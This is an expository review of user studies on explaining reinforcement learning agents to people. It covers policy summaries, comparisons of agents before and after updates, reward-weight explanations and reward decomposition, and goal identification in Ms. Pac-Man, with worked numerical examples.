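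Readers can miss what a written summary leaves out as easily as viewers can with a video, and the summary can also contain errors. Experts in reinforcement learning judged about 82% of the points in the written summaries to be correct, counting partly correct points as half. None of the experts who reviewed one summary agreed with its claim that the agent frequently checked for walls.

In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2024), people's preference for text was also a poor guide to which explanation helped them most. The study tested different explanations of a self-driving car's complete policy on 231 people. The participants found written explanations easier to use than a decision tree, a branching diagram of conditions that leads to an action, but they predicted the car's behaviour better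 with the tree.

### Knowing what is critical without knowing the reward

Even a complete set of critical states may reveal little about the reward function. Suppose the delivery robot reaches the top of a staircase, where driving on would destroy it. This state is critical whether the robot loses 5 or 20 points for a bump in the road, so a viewer who sees it stop there learns nothing about how it weighs bumps against time.

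The states that reveal this trade-off are often the least critical, because they are close decisions. An earlier example had four choices from which a viewer could learn how many minutes of delay the robot treats as equal to one bump. With weights of −2 per minute and −5 per bump, and a 10-minute bumpy route, those choices have the following gaps between the best and average action values.

| Extra time to avoid the bump | Total score: bumpy route / smooth route | Gap | Viewer's probability for the true figure, 2.5 |
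|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | −25 / −22 | 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 minutes | −25 / −24 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 3 minutes | −25 / −26 | 0.5 | 33% |
| 5 minutes | −25 / −30 | 2.5 | 25% |

A program looking for critical states would choose the 5-minute detour, but this viewer would learn nothing from it. One that teaches the weights would choose the 2-minute detour, whose gap is tied for the smallest.

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could work out an agent's priorities from important moments. They trained four highway-driving agents that earned different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane, and three Ms. Pac-Man agents with different priorities. Participants saw either important or randomly chosen moments. For each pair of rewards, they said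 which one the agent prioritized, or whether it was indifferent between them.

In Ms. Pac-Man, with 159 people, showing important moments led to significantly better answers than showing random ones (p = .002). In highway driving, with 127 people, it made no significant difference. The researchers suggest that the highway allows too few kinds of behaviour for the choice of moments to matter. The agents' rewards may also explain the highway result. Many important moments in Ms. Pac-Man involve the power pills and ghosts that the agents' priorities concern. On the highway, the most important moments are probably those when a crash is possible, and all four agents had the same penalty for crashing.

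Some participants saw still images with bar charts that split each action's value into the amounts expected from each reward, such as speed or lane changes. The charts significantly improved people's answers in both environments. For a highway agent that earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes, people were right 26% of the time with only videos of important moments and 55% of the time with images of those moments and the charts. Across the whole highway study, though, people who saw the charts were no more confident or satisfied than those who didn't.

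## Comparing an agent before and after an update

A person who corrects an agent has to judge both its old policy and its new one. For example, the owner of a delivery robot might teach it to stop cutting across a flower bed. The new policy keeps the robot out of the flower bed, but it may also keep it off all grass, so half the deliveries take twice as long. An owner who checks only the flower bed will think the correction worked.

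In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Matan Solomon, Ofra Amir and Omer Ben-Porat tested what to show people in this position. They built on a method that Amir and Yotam Amitai had developed for comparing two separate agents.

### Showing where two agents disagree

HIGHLIGHTS and similar methods summarize each agent separately, so the viewer may never see what one agent would have done in the other's place. The DISAGREEMENTS program that Amitai and Amir describe in *I Don't Think So* runs both agents together:

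1. One agent, the leader, plays the game. At every step, the program checks which action the other agent would choose.
2. When the choices differ, the program lets each agent continue separately for a few steps and records both paths.
3. It returns to the point where the paths split and follows the leader to the next disagreement.
4. It ranks the disagreements and shows the five most important, leaving out clips that largely repeat one another.

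The ranking depends on where the two paths end:

importance = |V(s₁) − V(s₂)|, where V(s) = V₁(s) + V₂(s)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the states that the two agents reach. V₁(s) and V₂(s) are the agents' estimates of how good a state is, based on their highest action value there and rescaled so that they are comparable. Amitai and Amir also considered ranking disagreements by how bad each agent rated the other's action, but two agents can differ sharply over one move and still reach the same state a few steps later.

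They tested the program with 74 people and three agents that played Frogger, a game in which the player guides a frog across a busy road and a river. The best agent averaged 110,000 points and the others 55,000 and 50,000. For all three pairs, people who saw disagreements picked the better agent significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos. Some of those who saw HIGHLIGHTS thought the best agent was indecisive, probably because one clip showed its frog hopping back and forth between logs. The two groups were about equally confident.

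The results were less clear when the agents had different priorities. In a second experiment, 45 people compared highway-driving agents rewarded for different things, such as speed or distance from other vehicles, and said which agent showed more of a given trait. Disagreements led to significantly better answers than HIGHLIGHTS for one pair of agents but not for the other. The improvement came mostly from one question, on which the HIGHLIGHTS video was misleading because it happened to show an agent only in the bottom lane.

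The ranking formula can hide a difference in priorities. Suppose a cautious car merges behind a lorry and a hurried one merges in front. The cautious car's values are 0.9 for merging behind and 0.5 for merging in front, and the hurried car's are 0.5 and 0.9. Each outcome's values add up to 1.4 across the two cars, so the importance is zero, although someone choosing between the cars needs to see this difference.

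Gajcin, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, criticize earlier comparison methods for assuming that agents differ only in ability. Their program keeps a disagreement only if both agents strongly favour their own action, rate the situation about equally highly and end up about equally well off by their own estimates. They tried it on a simplified version of the merging task that Huang and colleagues used. Two well-trained cars with the same reward function disagreed about 2,000 times or more in most comparisons, but none of the disagreements passed the filter. When one car had a much stronger incentive to make progress, 927 of 2,756 passed. The program then summarizes the remaining cases in a sentence, such as that a policy prefers smaller values of x, y and v. Gajcin and colleagues did not test whether people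 find this useful.

### Five rounds of corrections

Solomon and colleagues studied updates in a small gridworld with coloured balls, lava and a goal. They told participants how the game was scored:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Collecting a blue ball | 4 |
| Collecting a green ball | 2 |
| Collecting a red ball | −2 |
| Entering lava | −3 |
| Each step | −0.1 |

These weights took the place of the participants' own preferences, which gave the researchers a correct answer to whether an update had helped.

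The agent didn't learn new behaviour during the experiment. The researchers had trained six policies in advance, each on a different set of weights, so some avoided lava more strongly than others and some favoured different balls. An update meant switching from one of these policies to another. Each of the five rounds worked as follows:

1. The participant watched the agent play on one board.
2. They went back over its moves and, wherever they disagreed, entered the move they would have preferred.
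3. The program looked at policies close to the current one and selected the one that matched the most corrections from all the rounds so far.
4. The participant saw a demonstration of the old and new policies side by side, and chose which to keep.

The researchers warned participants that an update could make the agent worse. They recruited 308 people online, kept the data from 280, and varied only the last step.

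| Condition | What participants saw after an update | People |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstration | A notice that the agent had changed, with no option to refuse | 69 |
| Same board | Both policies on the board they had just corrected | 62 |
| Random board | Both policies on one of 18 varied boards | 76 |
| Greatest contrast | Both policies on a board where their scores differed most | 73 |

The choice of board can change whether an update looks like an improvement. Suppose the old policy collects only blue balls, and the new one also collects green and red balls. On the corrected board, which has no red balls, the old policy collects a blue ball in 10 steps and scores 3, while the new policy also collects a green ball, takes 14 steps and scores 4.6. On a board with one blue ball and two red ones, the old policy still scores 3, but the new one collects all three balls in 14 steps and scores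 −1.4. The same-board demonstration would therefore show a gain of 1.6 points, and the contrast demonstration would show a loss of 4.4.

### Better at rejecting harmful updates

The main measure was whether people kept the policy with the higher average score across the 18 boards. People in the group without a demonstration had no choice, so their result is the share of updates that helped, 65%. Someone who accepted every update would do about as well. People who saw the contrast board did significantly better than this (p < .0001), and better than people who saw the same board (p = .003) or a random one (p < .0001).

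Most of the contrast board's advantage over the same board came from harmful updates. When the new policy was worse, the contrast-board group chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the same-board group. When the new policy was better, the contrast board gave only a small advantage.

The same-board demonstration was better for the narrower question of which policy did better on the corrected board itself. People who had seen that board answered correctly more often than people who had seen the contrast board (p = .04). For updates that helped, accuracy was 89.8% with the same-board demonstration and 77.7% with the contrast board. A same-board demonstration therefore suits a robot's owner who cares only about how the robot handles the flower bed where it was corrected.

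The evidence on harmful updates comes from fairly few choices. The percentages and the test statistic are consistent with 56 correct choices out of 77 for the contrast board and 29 out of 69 for the same board. The analysis also treated every choice as independent, although one person could make up to five. This probably makes the p-values too small, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap of 31 percentage points.

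Showing people the board where the two policies differ most can also mislead them. Suppose the new policy gains 1.6 points on the corrected board and 0.4 points on each of 16 others, but loses 4.4 points on the last one. The new policy is better by 0.2 points on average, but the contrast demonstration would show only the loss. This may be good for safety, since a rare disaster can matter more than many small gains, but it doesn't tell people how the agent usually performs.

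### Letting the agent play for money

After the five rounds, participants chose whether they or the agent would play the next game, knowing that their bonus depended on the score. The contrast group handed over control most often. The difference was significant compared with the random-board group (p = .02), but not with the same-board group (p = .068) or the group without a demonstration (p = .078). These comparisons were one-sided, meaning they tested only for a difference in the expected direction, which makes the p-values about half as large as in ordinary tests.

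More trust is appropriate only if the agent performs well. The contrast group's agents were better, averaging 9.77 points across the 18 boards, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the group that had to accept every update. Within the contrast group, people who let the agent play had better agents than people who didn't (p = .006). There was no such difference in the other groups. This suggests that people who had seen the contrast boards had some idea of how good their agent was.

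It doesn't show that they made the right decision about the bonus, which depended on whether the agent would outscore *them*. On average, every group rated the agent as less skilled than themselves. On a scale where 4 meant equal skill, the contrast group's average rating was 3.64 and the same-board group's was 3.13.

People's satisfaction with the demonstrations did not reflect how much the demonstrations had helped them. Overall ratings were similar for all three kinds. When asked whether the demonstrations had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent, people rated the same board 5.06 out of 7 and the contrast board 4.55 (p = .042). The same board shows the effect of a correction most directly, but people who saw it accepted more than half of the harmful updates.

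### Do people assume that their feedback helped?

Solomon and colleagues attribute these mistakes to a bias in which people assume that an agent must have improved because they gave it feedback. A contrast board counteracts this assumption by showing a clear failure. They relate this bias to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, and to earlier findings that users often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse.

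However, the experiment doesn't isolate this bias. The program selects each new policy because it matches the participant's corrections, so the policy will often look better on the corrected board. In the group without a demonstration, 74% of updates improved the score on that board, compared with 65% across all the boards. Someone who accepts a harmful update after watching it succeed may be reasoning sensibly from unrepresentative evidence. The researchers could have measured the assumption itself by asking people to accept or reject an update before seeing any demonstration, but the group that saw no demonstration wasn't given that choice.

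In other experiments, however, giving feedback lowered people's trust in a system and their estimates of its accuracy, even when it had improved. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) reported this in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, where people corrected a simulated system that detected objects in images.

In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, the same researchers (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) later kept a face detector's accuracy fixed at 80% and asked people to estimate it after each of three rounds. The 107 people who checked the detector thought it became less accurate over time. Those who redrew its boxes perceived a larger decline than those who only marked its answers right or wrong. Telling people that the system was learning from them made no significant difference.

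In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, the system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the words that had influenced it most. This time people thought the system became *more* accurate. People who gave no feedback and had no reason to think the system was changing thought so too, so the assumption that feedback helps can't explain the result. The researchers suggest that people gradually came to accept the system's reasoning. They also suspect that correcting an obvious mistake, such as a missed face, makes the mistake more memorable, while choosing the most relevant words feels more like shaping the system to one's own views.

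Correcting a gridworld agent partly resembles both tasks, because walking into lava is clearly a mistake but there may be several good routes around it. People may well be too optimistic about updates in such a game, but these results give little reason to expect the same optimism everywhere.

### Choosing a board without knowing the preferences

The most serious objection to the contrast method is that the program chose the board using the true preference weights. It had the exact weights, such as a loss of 2 points for a red ball, so it could calculate exactly where the two policies' scores differed most. A robot in someone's home wouldn't have these weights. If it did, it could score both policies itself and keep the better one without asking the owner to judge.

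One replacement is the agents' own action values, which Amitai and Amir used. Their program needs no information about the user. They tested it with people, but only for comparing separate agents. The values may be least reliable after a bad update. If the new policy wrongly assigns a high value to collecting a red ball, that estimate can cancel out the old policy's low one, as in the example of the two cars.

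Another is to estimate the person's weights from their choices. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, developed a program that shows a user two paths, asks which is better and narrows down the weights the user might have. Each path is the best one for some set of weights that is still plausible. The program looks for a pair with high *regret*, which for a path P and a set of weights w is

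regret = cost of P under w / lowest possible cost under w

A high regret means that P would be a bad choice if w were the user's real weights. The program adds up the regret in both directions, and gives less importance to weights that the user's earlier answers make unlikely. In a driving simulation, the paths it selected were also easier to tell apart than those selected by a competing method. Simulated users picked the path that suited them better with an average probability of 0.94, compared with 0.84 for the competing method. Wilde and colleagues left tests with real users to future work. A similar calculation could select a board for comparing an old and a new policy.

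*Value Alignment Verification* gives some idea of how much accuracy might be lost by using estimated preferences. Its program learns a person's preferences from comparisons between driving paths, then uses them to build a short test for other agents. With a simulated person, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them had only six questions. A test built from real people's answers in a pilot study was 72% accurate. Because the agent takes the test, the result doesn't show whether estimated preference weights would select good demonstrations for a human viewer.

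None of these studies tested a replacement for the true weights with people judging an agent they had just corrected. Some errors in the estimated weights would probably do little harm, because the program needs only the size of each difference. Suppose the new policy collects two more red balls than the old one on one board, and one more green ball on another. Ignoring steps, the true differences are −4 and +2, so the program shows the first board. If it wrongly estimated that the person liked red balls, it would calculate +4 and +2 and still show that board, and the person would see the problem.

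The dangerous error is to estimate a weight of zero for red balls when the person does care about them. The differences then become 0 and +2, so the program would show the board with the extra green ball, and the update would look like an improvement. This could easily happen if the person had never corrected the agent near a red ball. As a precaution, the program could add a board for each feature on which the two policies behave differently, whatever its estimated weight, but the person would then have to watch more demonstrations after every update.

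## Telling people the reward function directly

A designer who knows an agent's reward function can tell people what it is. A label on the delivery robot could list its weights, −2 per minute and −5 per bump. An owner who read the label would know the exact trade-off between time and bumps, whereas demonstrations can only narrow it to a range.

Most robots' reward functions have more than two features, and a long list of weights is hard to take in. The owner also has to work out how the weights will affect the robot's behavior. Researchers have therefore compared short explanations with complete ones, measuring both how much people understood and how hard they had to work.

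### Complete lists, groups and examples

The main options appear in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*. For a delivery robot with six features, they might look like this:

| Kind of explanation | What the owner receives |
|---|---|
| Direct | All six features and their weights |
| Subset | Only the most important features and their weights |
| Abstraction | Two groups, such as "rough ground" and "delays", which each stand for three features |
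| Demonstrations | Examples of routes the robot takes |

Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah's *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of reward explanations by testing them on people. The study varied the number of features in the reward function and measured participants' understanding and *workload*, the mental effort a task demands relative to what a person has available.

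When the reward function had more features, people had a higher workload and understood it less well. Direct information worked well regardless of the number of features, but workload was also higher when that information was complete or nearly complete. Abstractions supported understanding better than anything else except direct information. When the reward function had many features, abstractions also came with a lower workload, and people rated them more favourably.

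Direct information probably did better than demonstrations because people who watch a robot have to infer its weights, while readers can look them up. But part of the advantage may come from the tests. Someone who has just read the weights can easily say which feature matters most, but that doesn't show whether they could predict a route.

Sanneman continued these experiments in her thesis, where she also varied how many tasks people had to do while they received an explanation. She again found that complete information helped people understand but made them work harder. Abstractions were a promising compromise, as long as the groups suited the task and the user. For example, a group called "rough ground" would be useful to most owners, but not to one who lives beside a marsh and needs to know that the robot's reward function penalizes mud far more than gravel.

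### Working out which features to group

Somebody has to choose the groups, and a person who does this by hand may choose badly. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used a method from information theory to form them automatically. The *information bottleneck* looks for the groups that maximize

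I(Y;Z) − β·I(X;Z)

X is the detailed description of a situation, such as the exact surface under the robot's wheels. Z is the group that the surface belongs to, and Y is the reward. The terms mean the following:

- **I(Y;Z)** is the *informativeness* of the groups, or how much a person learns about the reward from knowing the group. The unit is the bit, which is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.
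- **I(X;Z)** is their *complexity*, or how much of the original detail they preserve.
- **β** is the price of complexity. A higher β leads to fewer, broader groups.

Suppose a robot crosses six kinds of surface equally often. It loses 1 point per metre on paving slabs, concrete and asphalt, and 5 points per metre on gravel, cobbles and mud. An explanation could list all six surfaces, divide them into smooth and rough, divide them into pale (slabs, concrete and gravel) and dark (asphalt, cobbles and mud), or put them all in one group. With β at 0.5, the method scores these options as follows:

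| Explanation | Informativeness | Complexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six surfaces | 1 bit | 2.58 bits | −0.29 |
| Smooth and rough | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.50 |
| Pale and dark | 0.08 bits | 1 bit | −0.42 |
| One group | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

Grouping the surfaces into smooth and rough is the best choice. The full list is more complex but gives the owner no more information about the reward, because it only separates surfaces that lose the robot the same number of points. Grouping them into pale and dark is just as simple as smooth and rough but gives the owner almost no information about the reward. If β were above 1, putting all the surfaces in a single group would score best, and the owner would learn nothing.

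A drawback of informativeness is that it weights all confusions equally. Mistaking a loss of 5 points for a loss of 6 counts as much as mistaking it for a loss of 1. To evaluate their explanations, the researchers therefore used *reward distortion*, the average squared error of the best guess someone could make from the group alone. In the example, the smooth and rough groups have a distortion of 0, and the pale and dark groups have 3.6. If mud lost the robot 8 points instead of 5, the best guess for any rough surface would be a loss of 6, and the distortion of the smooth and rough groups would rise to 1.

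### Heat maps of squares and colours

The researchers then tested whether these quantities predict how people respond to an explanation. They expected workload to rise with complexity and understanding to fall with distortion. They ran two online experiments, each with usable data from 45 people.

In the first experiment, every square of a five-by-five grid had a reward between −1 and 1. Depending on the version, the rewards either fell steadily with distance from the best square or were random. Participants saw a heat map that divided the grid into between one and eight regions. Some heat maps grouped squares with similar rewards, while others divided the grid into strips that had little to do with the rewards. This let the researchers vary distortion without changing complexity.

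The second experiment used colours instead of squares. A colour's reward changed with the amount of blue in it, either smoothly or in steps. Participants saw a heat map of a colour chart, then had to plan a path through a separate grid of coloured samples.

There were two tests of understanding. One measured feature alignment by asking people to rank features by importance:

ranking score = pairs ordered the same way in both rankings / all distinct ordered pairs in either ranking

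Suppose the true order is A, B, C and a person answers B, A, C. The true ranking contains three ordered pairs (A above B, A above C, B above C), and the person's ranking shares the last two. It also contains B above A, so the two rankings have four distinct pairs between them. The score is 2/4, or 0.5, which means this one swap halves the perfect score of 1.

The other test measured policy alignment by asking people to draw the best path:

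path score = 1 − (best possible reward − reward of the person's path) / (best possible reward − worst possible reward)

If the best path earns 4 points, the worst loses 4 and the person's path earns 2, the score is 0.75. The researchers measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate factors such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration.

The table gives the correlations for each reward function.

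| Reward function | Distortion and ranking score | Distortion and path score | Complexity and workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, steady | −.97 | −.63 | .23 (not significant) |
| Grid, random | −.83 | −.68 | .53 |
| Colours, smooth | −.47 | Not significant | .24 (not significant) |
| Colours, stepped | −.40 | Not significant | .18 (not significant) |

The researchers also analyzed the two reward functions in each experiment together, allowing for differences between individuals. In both experiments, complexity was associated with workload and distortion with people's rankings, but distortion was associated with the quality of people's paths only in the grid experiment.

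Sanneman and colleagues give two explanations for the weak result with colours. Some people found the best path by luck even when their heat map gave them no useful information. The heat map was also separate from the grid where people drew the path, so they had to look up each colour's value and transfer it to the grid, whereas in the first experiment the map covered the squares they had to cross.

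The correlation of −.97 is very strong, probably because ranking the features required little more than reading the heat map. It shows that people could read the explanation, which is a minimal test of understanding. The evidence on workload is weaker, since only one of the four separate correlations was significant. The p-values reported for the colour experiment are also smaller than correlations of that size would normally give with 45 people, so those results should be treated with some caution.

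If the pattern holds, a designer could decide how much workload is acceptable and use the method to find the least distorted explanation within that limit. The designer would need to know the true reward function. The exact calculations would also become slow in a much larger environment, although faster approximations exist.

### One bar for each kind of reward

Weights describe what an agent cares about in general. An owner may instead want to know why it turned left just now. *Reward decomposition* answers this by splitting each action value into the amounts the agent expects from each kind of reward:

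Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + …

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues show these amounts as bars in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*. Suppose a delivery robot can go through a park or along a main road, and loses points for using its battery and for crossing traffic.

| Kind of reward | Park | Main road | Advantage of the park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | −16 | −24 | +8 |
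| Bumps | −15 | −5 | −10 |
| Battery | −4 | −10 | +6 |
| Traffic | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| Total | −36 | −43 | +7 |

The totals show only that the robot prefers the park. The bars also show the reason, which is that the savings in time and battery outweigh the bumps.

A chart with a dozen kinds of reward would have too many bars to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues therefore look for the *minimal sufficient explanation*, which starts with the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. The park's only disadvantage is 10 points for bumps. No single advantage outweighs that, but time and battery together are worth 14 points, so the explanation can leave out traffic. It then adds just enough disadvantages to show why each of those advantages is needed. Here it includes the bumps, because time alone, at 8 points, would not make up for them.

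The accuracy of the bars depends on the learning algorithm. One earlier algorithm learned each bar separately, as if the agent would go on to pursue only that kind of reward. In a small grid with gold and treasure, an agent trained this way stood next to the treasure and kept walking into a wall. The algorithm had calculated the gold bar as if the agent would later fetch the gold, and the treasure bar as if it would later fetch the treasure, but the agent did neither. Juozapaitis and colleagues use an algorithm that calculates every bar assuming that the agent will next take the action with the best *total*. They proved that the bars converge to the correct values, at least when the agent stores a separate value for every state and action.

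However, each bar multiplies the weight the agent gives something by how much of it the agent expects. The −15 for bumps in the park could mean three bumps at 5 points each or fifteen at 1 point each. The bars therefore explain a particular choice without stating the general rule.

### Bars and saliency maps in a strategy game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested whether bars give people a better mental model. They recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had studied computer science or taken an AI course. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) describes the experiment at greater length.

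The researchers built a simple strategy game in which an agent controls a tank surrounded by four objects, such as forts and cities, and must attack one of them. It gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies are damaged. At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted which object the agent would attack and gave their reasons. They then saw what it did. As an explanation, one group also saw reward bars, another saw saliency maps of what had most influenced the agent, and a third saw both. A control group saw neither.

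At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions. The researchers scored these descriptions mainly on four ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximize its score, attacks enemies rather than friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

Only the group that saw both explanations scored significantly higher than the control group (p = .005). Bars may still help on their own, since people who saw them, with or without maps, did better on average than people who didn't (p = .012). The same comparison for maps fell just short of significance (p = .086). With about 31 people per group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit from either explanation alone.

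The two explanations also drew attention to different things. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was trying to maximize its score, 36 had seen bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when it was about to die, 10 had seen saliency maps.

Eight people, all of whom had seen bars, noticed a flaw in the agent. It predicted large penalties for damaging its friends even when it was about to attack an enemy. During training, it had sometimes acted at random to explore the game, which occasionally meant attacking a friend. The learning algorithm included the penalties for these random attacks in the action values, and they remained there after the random moves had stopped. The bars accurately showed the values the agent had learned, including these errors.

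The prediction results were less favourable. On three of the 14 decisions, the people who saw both explanations were the least accurate group and the control group was the most accurate. For one of these decisions, a control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant who saw both explanations tried to combine the agent's health, the friend-or-enemy map and the enemies' health, and predicted a different target. No group's predictions improved noticeably over the 14 decisions.

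People who saw bars also reported higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps (p = .007). Those who saw both felt more pressed for time than expected from the separate effects of bars and maps. On four of the decisions, at least three-quarters of the control group predicted correctly without help, so Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people ask for an explanation when they need one.

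Septon and colleagues found a clearer benefit from bars, but they asked people which of two rewards an agent prioritized, and the bars show that fairly directly. Anderson and colleagues asked people to predict each decision before showing them its bars, so people had to apply what they had learned from earlier decisions.

### Naming the one thing a person has missed

People who already know most of a reward function only need to be told the parts they're missing. In a framework called Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation (RARE), a robot watches a human teammate, infers which part of the task's reward function the person seems not to know, and tells them about it. RARE's developers found this effective in a study where people and a robot worked together on a complex task.

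The Bayesian rule from earlier shows how such an inference can work. Suppose a dispatcher chooses routes for the delivery robot, and the robot starts with a 20% belief that the dispatcher doesn't know about the penalty for bumps. The dispatcher picks a 10-minute route with a bump over a 12-minute route without one. Someone who knows both weights would score these routes −25 and −24, and would choose the bumpy one 27% of the time under the exponential rule. Someone who knows only about time would score them −20 and −24, and would choose the bumpy one 98% of the time. The robot's belief that the dispatcher doesn't know about the penalty rises to 48%, and to 77% if the dispatcher makes the same choice again. The robot could then tell the dispatcher that each bump loses 5 points.

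This keeps the explanation short and delivers it when it is useful. But it assumes the robot's reward function is the right one. The dispatcher may know about the penalty and have chosen the bumpy route because a customer is in a hurry. *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching* (Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes, 2025) continues this line of work with an algorithm that generates explanations to reconcile a robot's understanding with that of its human collaborators.

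In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot learns a reward function from people, identifies a feature whose importance is still unclear, and asks for new demonstrations. One group of participants read an explanation that named the feature, another watched examples of the robot's behaviour, and a third received no guidance. People who read the explanation overwhelmingly reported emphasizing the named feature in their demonstrations, while those who watched the robot often misidentified the feature.

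Average workload did not differ significantly between the explanation that named the feature (25.6), the examples (28.3) and no guidance (28.1). The new demonstrations improved the robot's reward function most when the robot took into account that people had aimed them at a particular feature. For the narrow purpose of pointing out one feature, the explanation clearly worked better than the examples.

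### Rewards that have no readable weights

All these methods need a reward function with parts that someone can name. A robot may instead learn its reward function from people's ratings and store it in a neural network, which takes in a whole scene and returns a single score. None of the network's thousands or millions of weights is the penalty for a bump.

Researchers have adapted *counterfactual explanations* to this problem by showing a person part of a path, an altered version of it, and the reward for each. Suppose a robot passes one metre from a sleeping dog, and its learned reward function scores this path 7.1. In an altered version, the robot passes three metres away and scores 7.0. The owner can see that the function doesn't reward keeping away from the dog, and can correct it.

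Unlike an ordinary demonstration, this method can include paths the robot would never take. It also provides the contrast that Booth and colleagues found missing from most teaching with demonstrations. However, the owner still has to work out what caused the difference in score. The wider path is also slightly longer, so the function may add points for keeping away from the dog and subtract some for the extra distance. A smaller change would make the cause clearer but reveal less.

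The owner also learns little about other scenes from a single pair. The owner might conclude that the robot ignores animals, when in fact the network has learned to avoid cats but was never trained on a scene with a dog lying down. A list of weights applies wherever its features do, but people can't safely assume that a few scores from a neural network also apply to other scenes.

### From knowing the weights to predicting behaviour

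People who know an agent's reward weights still have to work out the best plan under them, and how hard this is depends on the environment. Even a five-by-five grid has 70 shortest routes between opposite corners, and a person who knows only the reward formula would have to score each square before comparing any routes.

The heat-map experiments suggest that an owner might learn more from a street map showing how many points the robot would lose on each street than from a label with two weights. The owner would still have to add up the points along a route, but wouldn't need to know where the bumps are or multiply anything. When the rewards appeared on the squares that people had to cross, less distorted maps led to better paths, and the researchers' fitted line predicts a path score close to the maximum of 1 for an undistorted map. With the colours, where people had to translate the map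 first, the benefit for planning was too small to detect.

Telling people the rewards can also correct a mistaken assumption without requiring them to do any arithmetic. In the strategy game, the agent ignored enemy tanks unless a tank was the only enemy. Many participants expected it to attack a tank that threatened a friendly city, and for one of these decisions, fewer than a quarter predicted correctly. The agent had learned from six kinds of reward, for damaging or destroying enemy forts, friendly forts, and towns or cities. None was for attacking tanks. Participants who saw bars predicted these decisions better than those who didn't, but a plain list of the six rewards might have worked just as well with less effort.

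The number of robots may also matter. In Sanneman's thesis experiments, people rated scenarios more favourably when more agents shared the tasks. She suggests that several simple, separate plans may be easier to understand than one complicated plan. However, the ratings were people's own assessments and did not test whether they could predict the agents' behaviour.

Even someone who can plan perfectly from an agent's reward function will predict its behavior correctly only if the agent pursues that function well. In Huang and colleagues' study of critical states, the better and worse cars were probably trained on the same reward function. If so, a label listing the function's weights would have been the same for both cars, and a passenger who read it would have expected them to drive equally well.

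## Can people name the agent's goal? A test in Ms. Pac-Man

Developers sometimes have to infer an agent's goal from its decisions, for example when a mistake in the reward function has led it to pursue something they never intended. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations help people do this in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (XRL is explainable reinforcement learning). One hundred people saw explanations of single decisions in Ms. Pac-Man and picked the agent's goal from four options. They were right 35% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, but they felt confident about more than half of their answers.

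### Four agents in the same maze

The maze in Ms. Pac-Man has many dots and four energy pills. The player normally loses a life by touching a ghost, but eating an energy pill turns the ghosts blue for a while, and the player can then eat them. The researchers trained four agents on this game, each with a different reward function.

| Goal | Reward | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Eat dots | +1 for each dot | Clears the maze while avoiding ghosts |
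| Eat energy pills and ghosts | +1 for each pill or blue ghost | Eats a pill, then hunts the ghosts |
| Survive | +0.5 for each step alive | Keeps away from ghosts |
| Lose a life | −0.5 for each step alive | Runs into ghosts, unless they are blue |

The researchers included the goal of losing a life, which no sensible player would pursue, because people looking for faults in an agent need explanations that also reveal goals they don't expect.

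The researchers selected 20 scenes from the game and generated explanations of what each agent would do in every scene. Each participant answered 16 questions, four for each kind of explanation, and rated their confidence in every answer. Participants never learned whether their answers were correct, and their accuracy did not improve during the survey.

Gyevnar and Towers (2025) had already proposed this kind of test in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that predicting an agent's next action reveals little about what it is trying to achieve over hundreds or thousands of actions. However, goal identification can't assess an explanation that gives away the goal, such as a label listing the reward function, just as a prediction test can't assess an explanation that names the next action.

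### Four ways to explain a decision

One explanation was a short video. The program searched a record of earlier play for a moment when the activity in the agent's neural network was similar to its current activity, then showed what the agent did next. The video therefore showed a plausible future for the agent, not the actual one.

Another was a forecast of the agent's rewards, which Towers, Du and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*. Reward bars split an action value by kind of reward, whereas this method splits it by time:

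Q(s, a) = E[R₀] + γ·E[R₁] + γ²·E[R₂] + …

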